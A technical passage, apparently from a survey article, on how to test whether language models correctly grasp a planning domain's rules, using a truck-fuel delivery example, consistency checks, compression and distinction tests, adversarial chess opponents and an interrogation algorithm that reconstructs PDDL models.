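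With its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 96% of the easy questions and 78% of the hard ones correctly, but at its medium setting it scored only 31% on the hard ones. Claude Opus 5 scored 93% on the easy questions and 72% on the hard ones. Random guessing would score about 25%. So even a strong model can get a long-range question wrong when it has every rule and no misleading associations. If a model answers that the stranded package can still reach the shop, it may have a false idea about fuel, or it may have lost track of the possibilities. Shorter questions can help to distinguish these two causes.

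### Changing the situation

To test whether a model applies a precondition, the questioner can ask the same question about two situations that differ in one fact. For example, they can ask whether truck t1 can drive from the depot to the shop when its tank is full, and then ask again with the tank empty.

| Full tank | Empty tank | What the answers suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The model applies the fuel precondition |
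| Yes | Yes | The model assumes that driving needs no fuel |
| No | No | Something else prevents the trip, such as a missing driver |
| No | Yes | The model probably misread the question |

The full-tank question is necessary because a model that answers no to everything would get the empty-tank question right. A model that guesses at random would still get both questions right a quarter of the time. Repeating the pair with different trucks, places and wordings makes luck less likely, since five correct pairs in a row would happen by chance only about once in a thousand attempts. It also helps to change a fact that shouldn't matter, such as where the package is. If that changes the answer about driving, the model may be reacting to any change in the description.

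But mentioning an empty tank gives the model a hint, much as including `has_fuel` in the vocabulary did. The questioner can make the hint less obvious by listing the whole state, with the fuel level among the other facts. It is better still to leave out the fuel level and describe what has happened. For example, the questioner can say that t1 started with a full tank and has driven from the depot to the shop, then ask whether it can drive back.

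This version tests an effect as well as a precondition. Suppose the model answers that a truck with an empty tank can't drive, but that t1 can drive back from the shop. It then applies the rule that driving needs fuel, but not the delivery file's rule that one trip uses up the whole tank. A follow-up question about how much fuel is left after the trip would help to confirm this. (A questioner can choose each question in light of the last answer, and can also look for answers that contradict one another.)

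If the prompt doesn't contain the delivery file, the model's assumption is reasonable, because most real trucks can make more than one trip on a tank. The test has still revealed a difference between that assumption and the task, which somebody needs to know about before letting the model plan.

This test covers only the conditions the questioner thinks of, so it could still miss an assumption about closed roads.

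### Changing the rules

When a test exposes a wrong assumption, the obvious remedy is to tell the model the right rule. To test whether the model will follow that rule, the questioner keeps the situation the same and changes what an action requires or does.

Suppose a vehicle, t1, has a full tank and drives from the depot to the shop. The question is whether it can drive straight back. In one version of the prompt, any trip empties the tank, and in the other, driving uses no fuel.

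| One trip empties the tank | Driving uses no fuel | What the answers suggest |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | The model follows the stated rule |
| Yes | Yes | The model falls back on the everyday idea that a tank lasts several trips |
| No | No | The model keeps the one-trip rule or assumes some other obstacle |
| Yes | No | The model probably confused the two rules |

A "yes" under the no-fuel rule proves little by itself, because someone who ignored the rule and thought of an ordinary truck would also say yes. The stated rule and the everyday assumption need to give different answers to the question. A better question is whether t1 can make a thousand trips without refuelling, because the rule implies that it can, while ordinary experience suggests that it can't.

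The wording of the new rule also matters. In the delivery file, "driving uses no fuel" removes an effect of `drive` but leaves the precondition `has_fuel`, so a truck with an empty tank still can't move. A model might reasonably take the sentence to mean that trucks don't need fuel at all, and answer that the empty truck can drive. The mistake would then be due to the ambiguous wording, not a failure to follow the rules. The rule would be clearer as "a truck must have fuel to start driving but uses none on the way."

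A model may also accept a new rule when asked about it directly and then miss what follows from it. Suppose truck t1 drives to the shop and leaves the package at the depot. With the original file, the package is stuck there. If driving uses no fuel, the truck can go back, load the package and deliver it. A good follow-up question is therefore whether the package can still get to the shop. A model that answers that the truck can drive back but the package can't be delivered has applied the new rule to one action without working through its consequences.

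If the prompt leaves the rules out, changing the situation can reveal what a model assumes about fuel. Changing a rule means stating the new one in the prompt, so the model's answer doesn't reveal what it would have assumed. The answer can show whether a correction is likely to work, and whether the model can handle a task whose rules differ from what it has learned to expect.

### Changing only the names

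Researchers have often tested whether a model relies on familiar knowledge by keeping a task's rules and changing the names. The best-known example is Mystery Blocksworld, which has the same states and actions as Blocksworld but gives them all uninformative names. Renaming doesn't make the task harder for a classical planner, but it may for a language model, which can no longer draw on what it has learned about blocks.

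Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, changed the names gradually. They took 40 Blocksworld problems and replaced 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and then 100% of the predicate and action names with meaningless tokens. The prompts always contained the full PDDL files, and the shortest plan for each problem stayed the same length. This separates a problem's structural difficulty, which they measure by the length of its shortest plan, from the difficulty of unfamiliar wording. These are the results for Qwen 2.5-72B, a model from 2024:

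| Names replaced | Valid plans |
|---|---|
| 0% | 67.5% |
| 25% | 62.5% |
| 50% | 47.5% |
| 75% | 37.5% |
| 100% | 40.0% |

The drop from 27 valid plans to 16 is large, but its exact size is uncertain because there were only 40 problems, and the two 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly. The model attempted every problem, and the extra failures came from malformed actions and actions whose preconditions didn't hold.

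Debnath and colleagues attribute the whole drop to how easily the model can interpret the names. That seems right, but it doesn't explain how the familiar names helped. They may have reminded the model of Blocksworld plans in its training data, or of how real blocks behave. Some failures may also have been copying errors. A plan counted as invalid if it contained a single action name that didn't belong to the renamed domain, so a model could understand the rules and still fail by miscopying a nonsense word.

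More recent models seem to depend less on familiar names, though to varying degrees. Disguising a planning domain still lowers GPT-5's performance, but by less than it lowered that of earlier models. *A2RBench* (2026) measured a similar effect on abstract puzzles by replacing familiar symbols, for example writing "a" instead of "0". GPT-5's accuracy fell from 41.3% to 23.6%, while GPT-5.2's fell only from 32.5% to 28.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell by less than two points.

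In Blocksworld, familiar names help because ordinary knowledge about blocks mostly agrees with the rules. In the delivery domain, familiar names could make a model perform worse, because the fuel rule goes against what most people know about trucks. A prompt can test this by calling the action `zib` and the fact `wug`, stating that `zib` requires `wug` and makes it false, and asking whether `zib` can happen twice in a row if nothing restores `wug`. If the model correctly answers no but lets the truck drive back under the same rule, its everyday idea of trucks probably caused the mistake. If it gets both wrong, it probably has trouble applying rules of this kind at all.

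### Language models as simulators

The questioner can also have the model predict the entire next state instead of asking about one fact at a time. Developers already use language models this way to train and test software agents, because a simulated shop or database is cheaper to build than a working one. A system that predicts how its environment changes is called a world model. It can be a set of written rules or, as here, a trained network.

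*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 400 actions in 167 simulated software environments. For each action, the model received the current state, the command and the code that carries it out, and had to predict the reply and list every change to the state. The researchers ran the code to get the correct answer and counted a predicted state as right only if it matched exactly.

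The models got the state right at least 99% of the time when the action changed nothing, but between 10% and 23% of the time when it changed something. Scores ranged from 36% to 72% with a single change, and no model scored above 4% with five changes.

The near-perfect scores are less impressive than they look, because a model that always predicted no change would get them too. Several models did answer that nothing had changed for actions that changed many things. The low scores are partly unfair because some actions record the time at which they run, which a model can't predict exactly without running the code. Liu, Hui and colleagues also ran this comparison with the models' reasoning modes turned off.

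Their most worrying finding is that a model can predict the right reply while getting the state wrong. For four of the models, when the predicted state was wrong after an action with three or more changes, the reply was still exactly right in 50% to 64% of cases. In the delivery domain, a simulator might similarly reply "t1 has arrived at the shop" but leave the tank full. This would be a latent failure, because an agent that sees only the reply would have no reason to suspect a mistake until the second trip.

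### Scoring a state by what an agent would do in it

Exact matching penalizes a wrong timestamp as much as a wrong fuel level. *Beyond State Consistency* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes scoring a predicted state by whether an agent would act the same way in it as in the real one. Its example is a page of search results from an online shop. If the simulator leaves out a few irrelevant products, the agent can still click on the right one. But if it leaves out the product the agent is looking for, the agent has to do something else, even though nearly all the text on the page is correct.

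Ideally, one would compare the agent's probabilities for every possible action in the two states. Commercial models rarely reveal these probabilities, so the researchers use a separate reference agent and look at only one action, the one that a recorded agent took next in the real environment. Let ℓ(real) be the average log-probability per token that the reference agent assigns to that action in the real state, and let ℓ(predicted) be the same figure in the predicted state. The score is

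*R* = −|ℓ(predicted) − ℓ(real)|.

The best possible value of *R* is 0, and taking its exponential puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. For an action one token long, the exponential is the smaller probability divided by the larger one. If the agent would click on the product with probability 0.8 in the real state and 0.08 in the predicted state, the result is 0.1. A prediction that makes the action too likely also lowers the score, because a simulator that makes the right move obvious is misleading too.

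To compare scoring methods, Huang, Chen and colleagues took correct states and removed either something irrelevant or the object that the next action needed. A useful method should give a lower score when the needed object is missing.

| Scoring method | Irrelevant content removed | Needed object removed |
|---|---|---|
| Same behaviour | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| Word overlap (F1) | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.47 | 0.82 |
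| Exact match | 0 | 0 |

Word overlap and the GPT-4o judge ranked the two states in the wrong order, because removing one important object changes very little text. Exact match gave both states zero, while the behaviour score ranked them correctly.

However, the behaviour score has a serious weakness as a test of what a model assumes, because it depends on the reference agent. If that agent ignores fuel when it decides whether to drive, it will act the same with a full or empty tank, so a prediction that gets the fuel wrong will score perfectly. The recorded action may also be one for which fuel doesn't matter yet, such as unloading the package. The score measures whether an error affects a particular agent's next choice, so it can miss an error that would matter to another agent or at a later step.

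### Why good single steps can make bad long predictions

If a simulator gets each step right with probability *p*, and errors are independent, it gets *n* steps in a row right with probability *pⁿ*. At 95% per step, that is about 36% over twenty steps. The formula is a useful warning, but real errors behave differently because some are harmless and others repeat the same mistake.

Huang, Chen and colleagues measured this by letting agents work in a simulated environment and then replaying their actions in the real one. One simulator, a small language model trained by other researchers, predicted 65% of steps in a text adventure game exactly. All 200 action sequences that GPT-5 produced in this simulator also succeeded in the real game. Qwen3-32B also succeeded at every task in the simulation, but only 49% of its sequences worked in the real game. When it played the real game directly, it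 could solve 97% of the tasks. The simulator's single-step accuracy on a fixed test set was the same for both agents, so it could not have been used to predict which agent's sequences would fail in the real game.

A planner can also make things worse by exploiting a simulator's mistakes. If the simulator doesn't account for the fuel that driving uses, plans with two trips look as good as plans with one. When the task calls for two trips, the planner will choose a two-trip plan, which will fail. A simulator that is too permissive therefore makes agents look more capable than they are. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, appeared to solve 85 of the 200 tasks in the simulated game but solved none in the real one. After the researchers trained the simulator with the behaviour score, false successes fell to 19.

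A high step score can hide such a mistake, as can a high F1 score for a written domain model. A simulator that leaves the tank full after a trip still gets five of the six facts right, and the error has no effect until someone asks for a second trip.

Other long-range questions are difficult even for a model that gets every single step right. To establish that the package can never reach the shop, a model has to rule out every possible sequence of actions, not just follow one correctly. Huang, Zhang and colleagues found a statistical sign of this difference, as two separate abilities explained their results better than one. Applicability, progression and validation depended mainly on the ability that improved with larger models and more reasoning. Reachability, action reachability and landmarks depended more on the other, which barely improved with either.

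The largest models tested had only 27 billion parameters, so this may not hold for leading models. GPT-5.6 Sol improved a lot on PetriBench with extra reasoning, which suggests it may not, although the PetriBench score combines several kinds of question.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues then tried to find out where the long-range answers go wrong. When they gave Qwen3.5-27B a complete and correct list of what could be reached, its score on reachability questions rose from 57% to 70%. When they asked it to write a program to produce the list, the score fell to 35%, mostly because the program got the rules wrong or explored the states incorrectly. Across all eight kinds of question, the programs listed the states correctly in 325 of 1,040 cases, and every final answer in those cases was right.

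## Testing whether the model's answers are consistent

A new task has no answer key, but a tester can still check the model's answers for contradictions. If a model answers that driving needs fuel but accepts a plan in which a truck drives on an empty tank, at least one answer is wrong, whatever the real rules are.

### Links between answers

The definitions of preconditions, effects and plans tie a model's answers together. Here are some of the links in the delivery domain:

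| If the model answers that... | it should also answer that... |
|---|---|
| Driving needs fuel | t1 can't drive with an empty tank |
| t1 can't drive with an empty tank | A plan in which it does so is invalid |
| Driving empties the tank | t1 has no fuel after driving to the shop |
| Every successful plan loads p1 into t1 | A plan that never loads p1 fails |
| p1 can never reach the shop | No plan gets it there |

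None of these links depends on facts about trucks, so they would also hold for an action called `zib`. The questioner can test the last link by asking for a plan. Models often produce a plan even when none exists. The systems that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested recognised unsolvable tasks in fewer than 10% of attempts.

If the model has written out its preconditions and effects, that list can serve as the answer key. A program can apply the list to a situation, as a plan checker does, and compare the result with the model's direct answers. (It can also run the model's plans against the list. Models do break rules that they have in front of them, and *PSALM-V* (2025) therefore has a program check the first five steps of each proposed plan.)

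If the model lists fuel as a condition for driving but then answers that a truck with no fuel can drive, its answers contradict each other. But if it answers that a truck can't drive even though every listed condition holds, the list may only be incomplete. The questioner can then ask what is stopping the truck, which might reveal a missing condition, such as the road being open.

Answers can also conflict when no two of them do. Take these three:

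- A truck needs fuel to drive.
- One trip empties the tank.
- t1 can drive to the shop and straight back without refuelling.

A set of answers is consistent if at least one domain model makes all of them true. Any two of the three answers can be true together. For example, the first and third are both true if a tank lasts several trips, and the second and third are both true if the truck runs without fuel. But no domain model makes all three true, so a questioner who checks answers only in pairs would miss the conflict.

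*Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) uses a guessing game to test whether a model's answers are consistent. One language model receives ten numbers, secretly picks one and answers yes-or-no questions about it from another model. If its answers rule out all ten numbers, it can't have kept to a single choice. Similarly, when a planning prompt leaves out how far a truck can go on one tank, the model has to assume a figure, and it may not assume the same one each time.

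### Counting violations

Each link is an if-then statement, so only cases in which the model gives the "if" answer can break it. For example, a model might say that driving needs fuel. The questioner then describes 50 situations in which t1 has an empty tank, and asks each time whether t1 can drive to the shop. If the model answers no in 40 cases and yes in 10, it breaks the first link in the table 20% of the time.

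The questioner asks in a separate conversation whether a plan containing that drive would work, because in the same conversation the model could just repeat itself. Of the 40 situations in which the model had ruled out the drive, it accepts the plan in 6, so the violation rate for the second link is 15%. The other ten situations don't count because the second link applies only when the model has ruled out the drive.

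Some violations will happen by chance, because language models usually choose each word partly at random and can answer the same prompt differently. Repeating each question word for word gives a baseline for this variation. If the answer to an identical question changes 10% of the time, a violation rate of 15% is only weak evidence that the model is making conflicting assumptions.

Turning down the randomness doesn't remove this variation. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026), five language models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote world models of games. Each received the same prompts three times at temperature zero, the setting at which a model should always choose its most probable next word. The F1 scores of the three attempts still had an average standard deviation of 0.168. All three attempts matched the reference in only 4 of the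 45 combinations of language model and game.

An unclear task can also cause such differences. When all five models diverged on the same game, the researchers thought this was probably because the game had several reasonable interpretations. Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to differ on a basic assumption about a task, whether an action always has the same result. In open-ended situations, 10 of 11 world models from Claude included chance events, compared with 1 of 11 from GPT-5.6 Sol.

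When the answers are probabilities, arithmetic provides the link. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) describes such a check for medical cases. The researchers divide the possibilities into groups, ask the model how likely each group is and how likely the outcome is within it, and compare the weighted average with the model's direct answer. For a delivery, the rule is

P(delivered) = P(fuel) × P(delivered | fuel) + P(no fuel) × P(delivered | no fuel).

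If the model puts the chance of a full tank at 0.7, and the chance of delivery at 0.9 with a full tank and 0.1 without one, its overall chance of delivery should be 0.63 + 0.03 = 0.66. A direct answer of 0.9 would be off by 0.24. The researchers point out that someone can sincerely hold inconsistent beliefs, so a gap like this doesn't prove that the answers misreport what the model assumes.

### Rewording a question and replacing it

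A common consistency check is to ask the same question in different words. Evidence from GPT-4o suggests that this check is too easy to pass. *World Models and Consistent Mistakes in LLMs*, a 2025 workshop paper by Wolfram and Schein, found that the model's mistakes stayed the same when only the phrasing or language of the prompt changed. But substantially different prompts that relied on the same underlying information often gave inconsistent results.

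The first finding means that the mistakes had a stable cause and weren't just random slips or reactions to a particular wording. The second suggests that GPT-4o, unlike a planner that uses one domain file for every problem, did not draw all its answers from one shared picture of the world. It may have had a separate stable answer for each kind of question.

Asking several different questions that depend on the same fact tells a tester more than repeating one question in several languages. If a model says in English, French and German that a tank lasts two trips, the tester has learned how it answers that question, but the model might still plan a route with three trips on one tank. The tester could also ask how much fuel is left after one trip, whether a stranded package can still be delivered, and where on a long route the truck should refuel.

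*Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) uses related questions in this way to distinguish a structured understanding of a fact from memorisation. A model that understands the fact should also answer the related questions coherently, while one that has memorised it may get them wrong.

*GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (2026) changed the setting instead of the question. GPT-4o predicted what characters would do in two invented worlds, one about containers and one about movies, where every behaviour in one had a counterpart in the other. The researchers compared its predictions with six candidate models of how people choose their actions. The same candidate, based on human reasoning about other minds, fitted best in both worlds, but notably less well in the movie world, so GPT-4o applied roughly the same pattern in both but less reliably in the second.

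Newer models may be more coherent than GPT-4o. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) inferred a hidden belief from models' outputs and tested how well it predicted other outputs. They concluded that it is useful to describe highly capable models as holding beliefs, and that more capable models are generally more predictable. This is compatible with the GPT-4o results, because a belief can predict much of what a model does and still fail to carry over to an unfamiliar kind of question.

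### Why consistent answers can be wrong

Consistency checks can show that at least one answer is wrong, but they can't prove that any answer is right. Suppose a model always assumes a tank lasts two trips, when in the delivery file it lasts only one. The model answers that t1 can drive to the shop and back, that the tank is then empty, and that a third trip is impossible. It rejects every plan with three trips and accepts those with two. These answers pass every check in this section because they all follow from the same wrong assumption. Many domain models are free of contradictions, so identifying the correct one requires facts about the task.

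In an informal test described in *The Carwash Test, Part II*, the blogger chorrocks asked models whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 feet away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. With reasoning turned off, four versions of GPT, from 5.2 to 5.5, recommended walking in exactly the same words. All four missed the same precondition of washing a car, so comparing their answers would not have revealed the mistake. With reasoning on, every GPT model except 5.4 passed. Models from one company may share training data and methods, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources.

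Inconsistency is still a useful warning sign. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) had agents repeat the same tasks and counted the different action sequences they used. When GPT-5 used at most two sequences on a task, it was right 85.9% of the time, compared with 53.1% when it used more. Much of this gap comes from task difficulty, since agents tend to both repeat their behaviour and answer correctly on easy tasks. Among easy tasks alone, the gap was 6.8 percentage points.

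On hard tasks, agents that behaved consistently were still wrong more often than not. They behaved consistently in 61 combinations of task and model, and the automatic scoring marked 52 of these wrong. The researchers count about 70% of the 52, or roughly 36, as genuine cases of an agent settling on a wrong answer.

### Telling situations apart by what can happen next

The checks so far compare answers about one or two steps, but some mistakes appear only after many steps. If the truck could make 100 trips on a full tank, a model that ignored fuel would still be right about whether it could drive, except when the tank was empty. A tester could ask about hundreds of ordinary situations without noticing the mistake.

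A result from the 1950s, the Myhill-Nerode theorem, suggests a better test. It concerns systems with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, such as board games, street maps or the delivery domain. In such a system, two histories lead to equivalent states exactly when the same continuations are legal after both. If they lead to different states, some continuation is legal after one and illegal after the other, though it may be long. (States count as different here only if they differ in what can legally follow.)

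A tester can therefore study how a model treats states without looking inside it. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a variant of the game Connect 4 to illustrate why the continuations need to be long. Two players take turns dropping disks into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows until it is full, even if someone gets four in a row. The only rule is that nobody may drop a disk into a full column.

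Now take a "model" that ignores the board and gives every column a probability of one in seven. If we count every combination of column heights once, each column has 1,001 possible heights, from 0 to 1,000, and only one of them is full. The share of positions with no full column is

(1000/1001)⁷ ≈ 99.3%.

Any move the model picks in any of these positions is legal, so it scores more than 99% on a test of next moves even though it has no information about the board.

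A model that is right about every possible next move after every legal history has the rules exactly right, but a model that is almost always right may have learned almost nothing. To expose this, a tester has to check long sequences of moves. Suppose each column of a board holds 1,000 disks, and two boards are identical except that the first column contains three disks on one and five on the other. Every column has room, so all seven moves are legal on both boards. If the players keep dropping disks into the first column, the 996th is legal on the board that started with three and illegal on the other. No shorter sequence distinguishes the two boards.

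### Compression and distinction

Vafa and colleagues turn this idea into two tests. The compression test checks whether the model allows the same continuations after two histories that lead to the same state. In the delivery domain, "load p1" and "load p1, unload it, load it again" leave everything in the same place, so the model should allow the same continuations after both.

The distinction test takes two histories that lead to different states and checks whether the model tells them apart correctly. For example, if a full tank lasts two trips, "drive, drive" is legal with a full tank but illegal with one trip left.

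For the exact definitions, let *D* be the set of continuations that are really legal after the first history but not after the second. Let *B* contain the members of *D* that stop at the first step where the difference appears. *D*′ and *B*′ are the same sets according to the model. Then

distinction recall = |*B* ∩ *D*′| / |*B*|

distinction precision = |*B*′ ∩ *D*| / |*B*′|.

Recall is the share of real differences that the model reproduces, and precision is the share of the model's differences that are real. When the two histories lead to the same state, there are no real differences, so the compression score for the pair is 1 if *B*′ is empty and 0 otherwise. Vafa and colleagues average each measure over many pairs.

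A model needs to pass both the compression and distinction tests. The Connect 4 model that treats all histories alike gets a perfect compression score but a distinction recall of 0. A model can also fail the compression test by treating the same state differently depending on the history that led to it.

In practice, the sets are too large to list, so the researchers sample from them. Language models give almost every continuation at least a tiny probability, so the researchers count a step as allowed only if its probability is above 1%.

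### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues tried the tests on models they had trained from scratch to give directions in Manhattan. The street map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example gave a starting point, a destination and a list of turns, such as "north" or "east". The models never saw a map. One model learned from shortest routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides, one from shortest routes with simulated traffic, and one from random walks through the streets.

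All three seemed to know the city. Given new pairs of start and end points, they produced valid routes 96% to 99% of the time, and 97% of the first model's routes were the shortest possible. Linear probes could read the current intersection from the models' activations in more than 90% of cases. The new measures gave a very different picture:

| Training routes | Legal next turns | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
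|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest with traffic | 100% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The figures for legal turns are rounded, and no model was perfect. The random-walk model could tell different situations apart but often failed to recognise when two were the same. Its compression score would have been 1.00 if the researchers had looked only one turn ahead.

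The researchers also drew the map that each model's routes implied. Their program used real streets wherever it could and added an invented one only when a route required it. The maps included streets that ran in physically impossible directions and others that had to pass over neighbouring streets. To test whether occasional errors could explain this, the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the random-walk model's error rate. The map from these routes looked much more like Manhattan.

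So the mistakes were more than random errors in a correct map. *Large Language Models* (2024), a framework for economists who use these systems in research, warns against assuming that such mistakes are only random. It cites a later experiment on planetary orbits, in which a model predicted the planets' movements accurately without learning Newtonian physics.

The flaws began to matter when detours interrupted the route. Vafa and colleagues replaced some of a model's turns with other legal turns from which it could still reach the destination, then let it continue. Without detours, 99% of the shortest-route model's routes were valid. That fell to 69% when each turn had a 1% chance of a random detour, and to 8% when the chance was 10%. The random-walk model's routes were all still valid at 10%, and 74% were valid when three-quarters of its turns were detours.

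A plausible reason is that shortest routes contain only sensible turns, so a model trained on them doesn't have to distinguish illegal turns from legal ones that waste time. Random walks include many legal but pointless turns, so they provide more evidence of which turns are legal. The same pattern appeared in the board game Othello, where a model trained on championship games had a compression score of 0.00 and one trained on artificial games scored 0.98.

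### An opponent that looks for mistakes

Random detours reveal only the mistakes they happen to trigger. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, searched for mistakes deliberately, using chess. They trained 24 small models, each with 86 million parameters, on lists of moves such as "e2e4", without giving them the rules in words. Some models learned from random legal games, and others from games by people or chess programs.

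Their standard is that a model's chosen move must be legal after every possible legal sequence of moves, so a single counterexample is enough to fail a model. Only the move the model would play matters, so there is no need to decide how probable a move must be before it counts as allowed.

In each test game, the model played black against an opponent that always moved legally, and play continued until the model made an error or the game ended. The researchers started from 1,000 openings in the model's training data and tried several kinds of opponent. The strongest looked one step ahead and chose the legal move after which the model assigned the highest probability to any single illegal reply.

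These are the results for a model trained on ten million random games simply to predict the next token:

| How the opponent chose white's moves | Games in which the model made an error |
|---|---|
| The model's own preferred move | 17% |
| The move the model considered least likely | 52% |
| The move that most confused a probe of the board position | 54% |
| A random legal move | 67% |
| The move most likely to provoke an illegal reply | 97% |

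An error could be an illegal move or a false signal that the game was over. When the model's own preferences decided white's moves, it made an illegal move in 6% of games and wrongly ended the game in 9%. Against the strongest opponent, the figures were 44.5% and 50%. The separate figures add up to about two points less than the totals in the table. Illegal moves increased even when counted separately, but they ended fewer than half of the games against the strongest opponent.

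In ordinary test games, which resemble those this model learned from, 99.86% of its moves were legal. This is compatible with the 97% figure, which measures how often an opponent deliberately trying to make the model break the rules can succeed. Neither figure predicts how often the model would err against an ordinary player.

The choice of opponent affected how good a model looked. An opponent that picked the least likely moves, an idea taken from Vafa and colleagues' detours, exposed fewer failures than one that moved at random. A tester who used only the first opponent would have missed nearly half of the failures.

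Models trained on human games seemed much sounder when play began from a familiar opening. The strongest opponent then beat a model trained on 16 million human games less than 40% of the time. When play began after 60 random legal moves, the opponent's success rate rose to 86%. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the model had mostly been staying within familiar positions, where it didn't need a full grasp of the rules. They repeated the main experiment with models of a different design, similar to Meta's LLaMA, and again found none that was sound.

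They also tested whether the models used the board position that a probe could read from their activations. In the ten-million-game model, the opponent that tried to confuse the probe forced some illegal moves, but only 14% of these would have been legal on the board the probe reported. The rest were illegal on the probe's board too, and the model still played them. A tester who looked only at the probe would have overestimated how well the model followed the rules.

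### What carries over to general language models

We can infer little about commercial language models from these percentages. The taxi and chess models were small, learned only from sequences of moves, and had to answer without reasoning first. A commercial model has read the rules of chess and can work through a position before it replies. The Connect 4 argument still applies, because it concerns the test, and a high score on ordinary next steps is weak evidence that any model has the rules right.

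Vafa and colleagues gave several language models puzzles about seating three people in three chairs. For the compression test, they used two different sets of clues that left the same arrangements possible and asked whether a further statement was allowed. The test needs only a prompt, so it works on models that don't reveal their probabilities. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the whole arrangement, but it scored 0.21 on the compression test. The best score on that test was 0.53, from Qwen 1.5 110B.

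The scoring is strict because a model fails a pair if its verdicts differ on any of up to five statements. If the verdicts were independent, a model that gave matching verdicts on 73% of statements would pass all five about 21% of the time. These models are also old, and current ones would probably handle three chairs easily.

Emami and colleagues found that training data affected their Gemma 2 planners in the same way as in the taxi experiment. In a domain where airplanes carry packages between cities, planners trained on random walks gave every legal next action a higher probability than every illegal one in 82% of cases. Planners trained on optimal plans did so in only 4% of cases, although their plans were almost always valid.

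However, learning which actions are legal didn't make the random-walk versions better at unfamiliar problems. When the number of blocks in Blocksworld rose from at most five to six or more, they reached none of the goals. Versions trained on optimal plans reached 59% of the goals with six blocks.

Language models used as simulators also do worse on unfamiliar behaviour. *From Word to World* (2025) trained Qwen2.5 on examples from GPT-4o to simulate text-based environments, then measured how well action sequences from the simulation carried over to the real environment. This consistency ratio was 96% in a household game but usually below 80% in an online shop, where searches can return almost anything. It was also often below 70% when a weaker agent, GPT-4o-mini, chose the actions, because its behaviour differed more from the training examples.

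Someone testing a planner can use the detour idea without access to the model's probabilities. After the model has planned a delivery, the tester changes something partway through, such as sending the truck to the wrong shop, and asks the model to continue from there. Unusual but legal situations are the most useful, since a model can handle familiar ones by following a familiar plan.

Scoring the new plan still requires the true rules. Balogh and Jelasity's opponent had to know which replies were illegal, just as Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues needed their hidden PDDL files. Without the rules, the tester can look for contradictions but can't tell which side is right. Even if many tests find no contradiction, they cover only the situations the tester tried.

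The compression test comes closest to working without the rules, as long as the two histories lead to the same state on any reasonable view of the task. Loading two packages in either order is a fairly safe example, but driving to the shop and back isn't, because it leads to the same state as staying at the depot only if driving uses no fuel. The round trip is still useful for testing what the model assumes about fuel. If the model allows exactly the same continuations after the trip as after no trip, including long ones, it is treating driving as using no fuel.

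## Reconstructing a domain model by choosing each question from the last answer

In the tests so far, a person has to decide what to ask about, such as fuel, roads or load limits. A program can make that choice instead. It keeps track of the domain models that fit the answers so far, looks for a question on which two of them disagree, and drops whichever one the next answer contradicts. When no question can distinguish the remaining models, the program has a domain model that fits the answers, in a PDDL file that a person can read.

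Verma, Marpally and Srivastava (2019), in *Asking the Right Questions*, describe such a program, the Agent Interrogation Algorithm. They had in mind a user who has a delivery robot but can't inspect its software. The algorithm needs the names and parameters of the robot's actions, a set of predicates the user understands, and a robot that can answer questions about hypothetical plans. The robot doesn't have to be able to interpret PDDL or list the preconditions of its actions.

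### Seven options for each action and fact

The algorithm fills in two entries for each pair of an action and a fact. The precondition entry records whether the fact must be true, must be false, or doesn't matter. The effect entry records whether the action makes the fact true, makes it false, or leaves it unchanged. Of the nine possible combinations, two are redundant because an action that requires a fact to be true doesn't need to make it true, and the same goes for false, so seven remain.

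Two actions and five facts form ten pairs, so they allow 7¹⁰ domain models, or about 280 million. The delivery domain has 11 pairs, because `load_truck` and `unload_truck` can each involve four facts about their package, truck and location, and `drive` can involve three about its truck and two locations. It therefore allows 7¹¹ domain models, or almost two billion.

The algorithm starts with an empty domain model and fills in one entry at a time, without listing all two billion possible models. The delivery domain has only 22 entries, and each answer rules out a huge number of models. If the agent can load a truck that has no fuel, for example, `load_truck` doesn't require fuel, which rules out about 565 million models.

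### Finding a question that separates two candidates

At each stage, the algorithm takes two candidate domain models that differ in only one entry. It gives a planner a combined problem with two copies of every fact, one for each candidate. The planner may use any action that at least one candidate allows. Its goal is to reach a point where the two copies differ, or where only one candidate allows the next step. Any plan that reaches such a point can serve as a question, because the two candidates predict different answers to it.

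The algorithm then gives the agent this plan and a starting state. The agent reports how many steps it can carry out and which facts are true when it stops. If the report refutes one of the candidates, the algorithm discards that candidate and continues. In tests on ten competition domains, the longest plans the algorithm asked about had three steps.

### Loading the same package twice

Verma and colleagues illustrate this by asking what happens if a delivery agent loads the same package twice. Suppose package p1 and truck t1 both start at the depot. Two candidates agree that `load_truck` requires the package and the truck to be in the same place, and that it puts the package in the truck. After loading, p1 is no longer at the depot in candidate A but is still there in candidate B.

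| | Steps completed | Facts true at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate A predicts | 1 | p1 is in t1; t1 is at the depot |
| Candidate B predicts | 2 | p1 is in t1; p1 is at the depot; t1 is at the depot |
| The agent reports | 1 | p1 is in t1; t1 is at the depot |

Candidate B gets the number of steps and the final state wrong. A person might never think to check for this mistake, since nobody plans to load a package that is already in the truck. But a planner using candidate B could also load p1 into a second truck and deliver it to two places.

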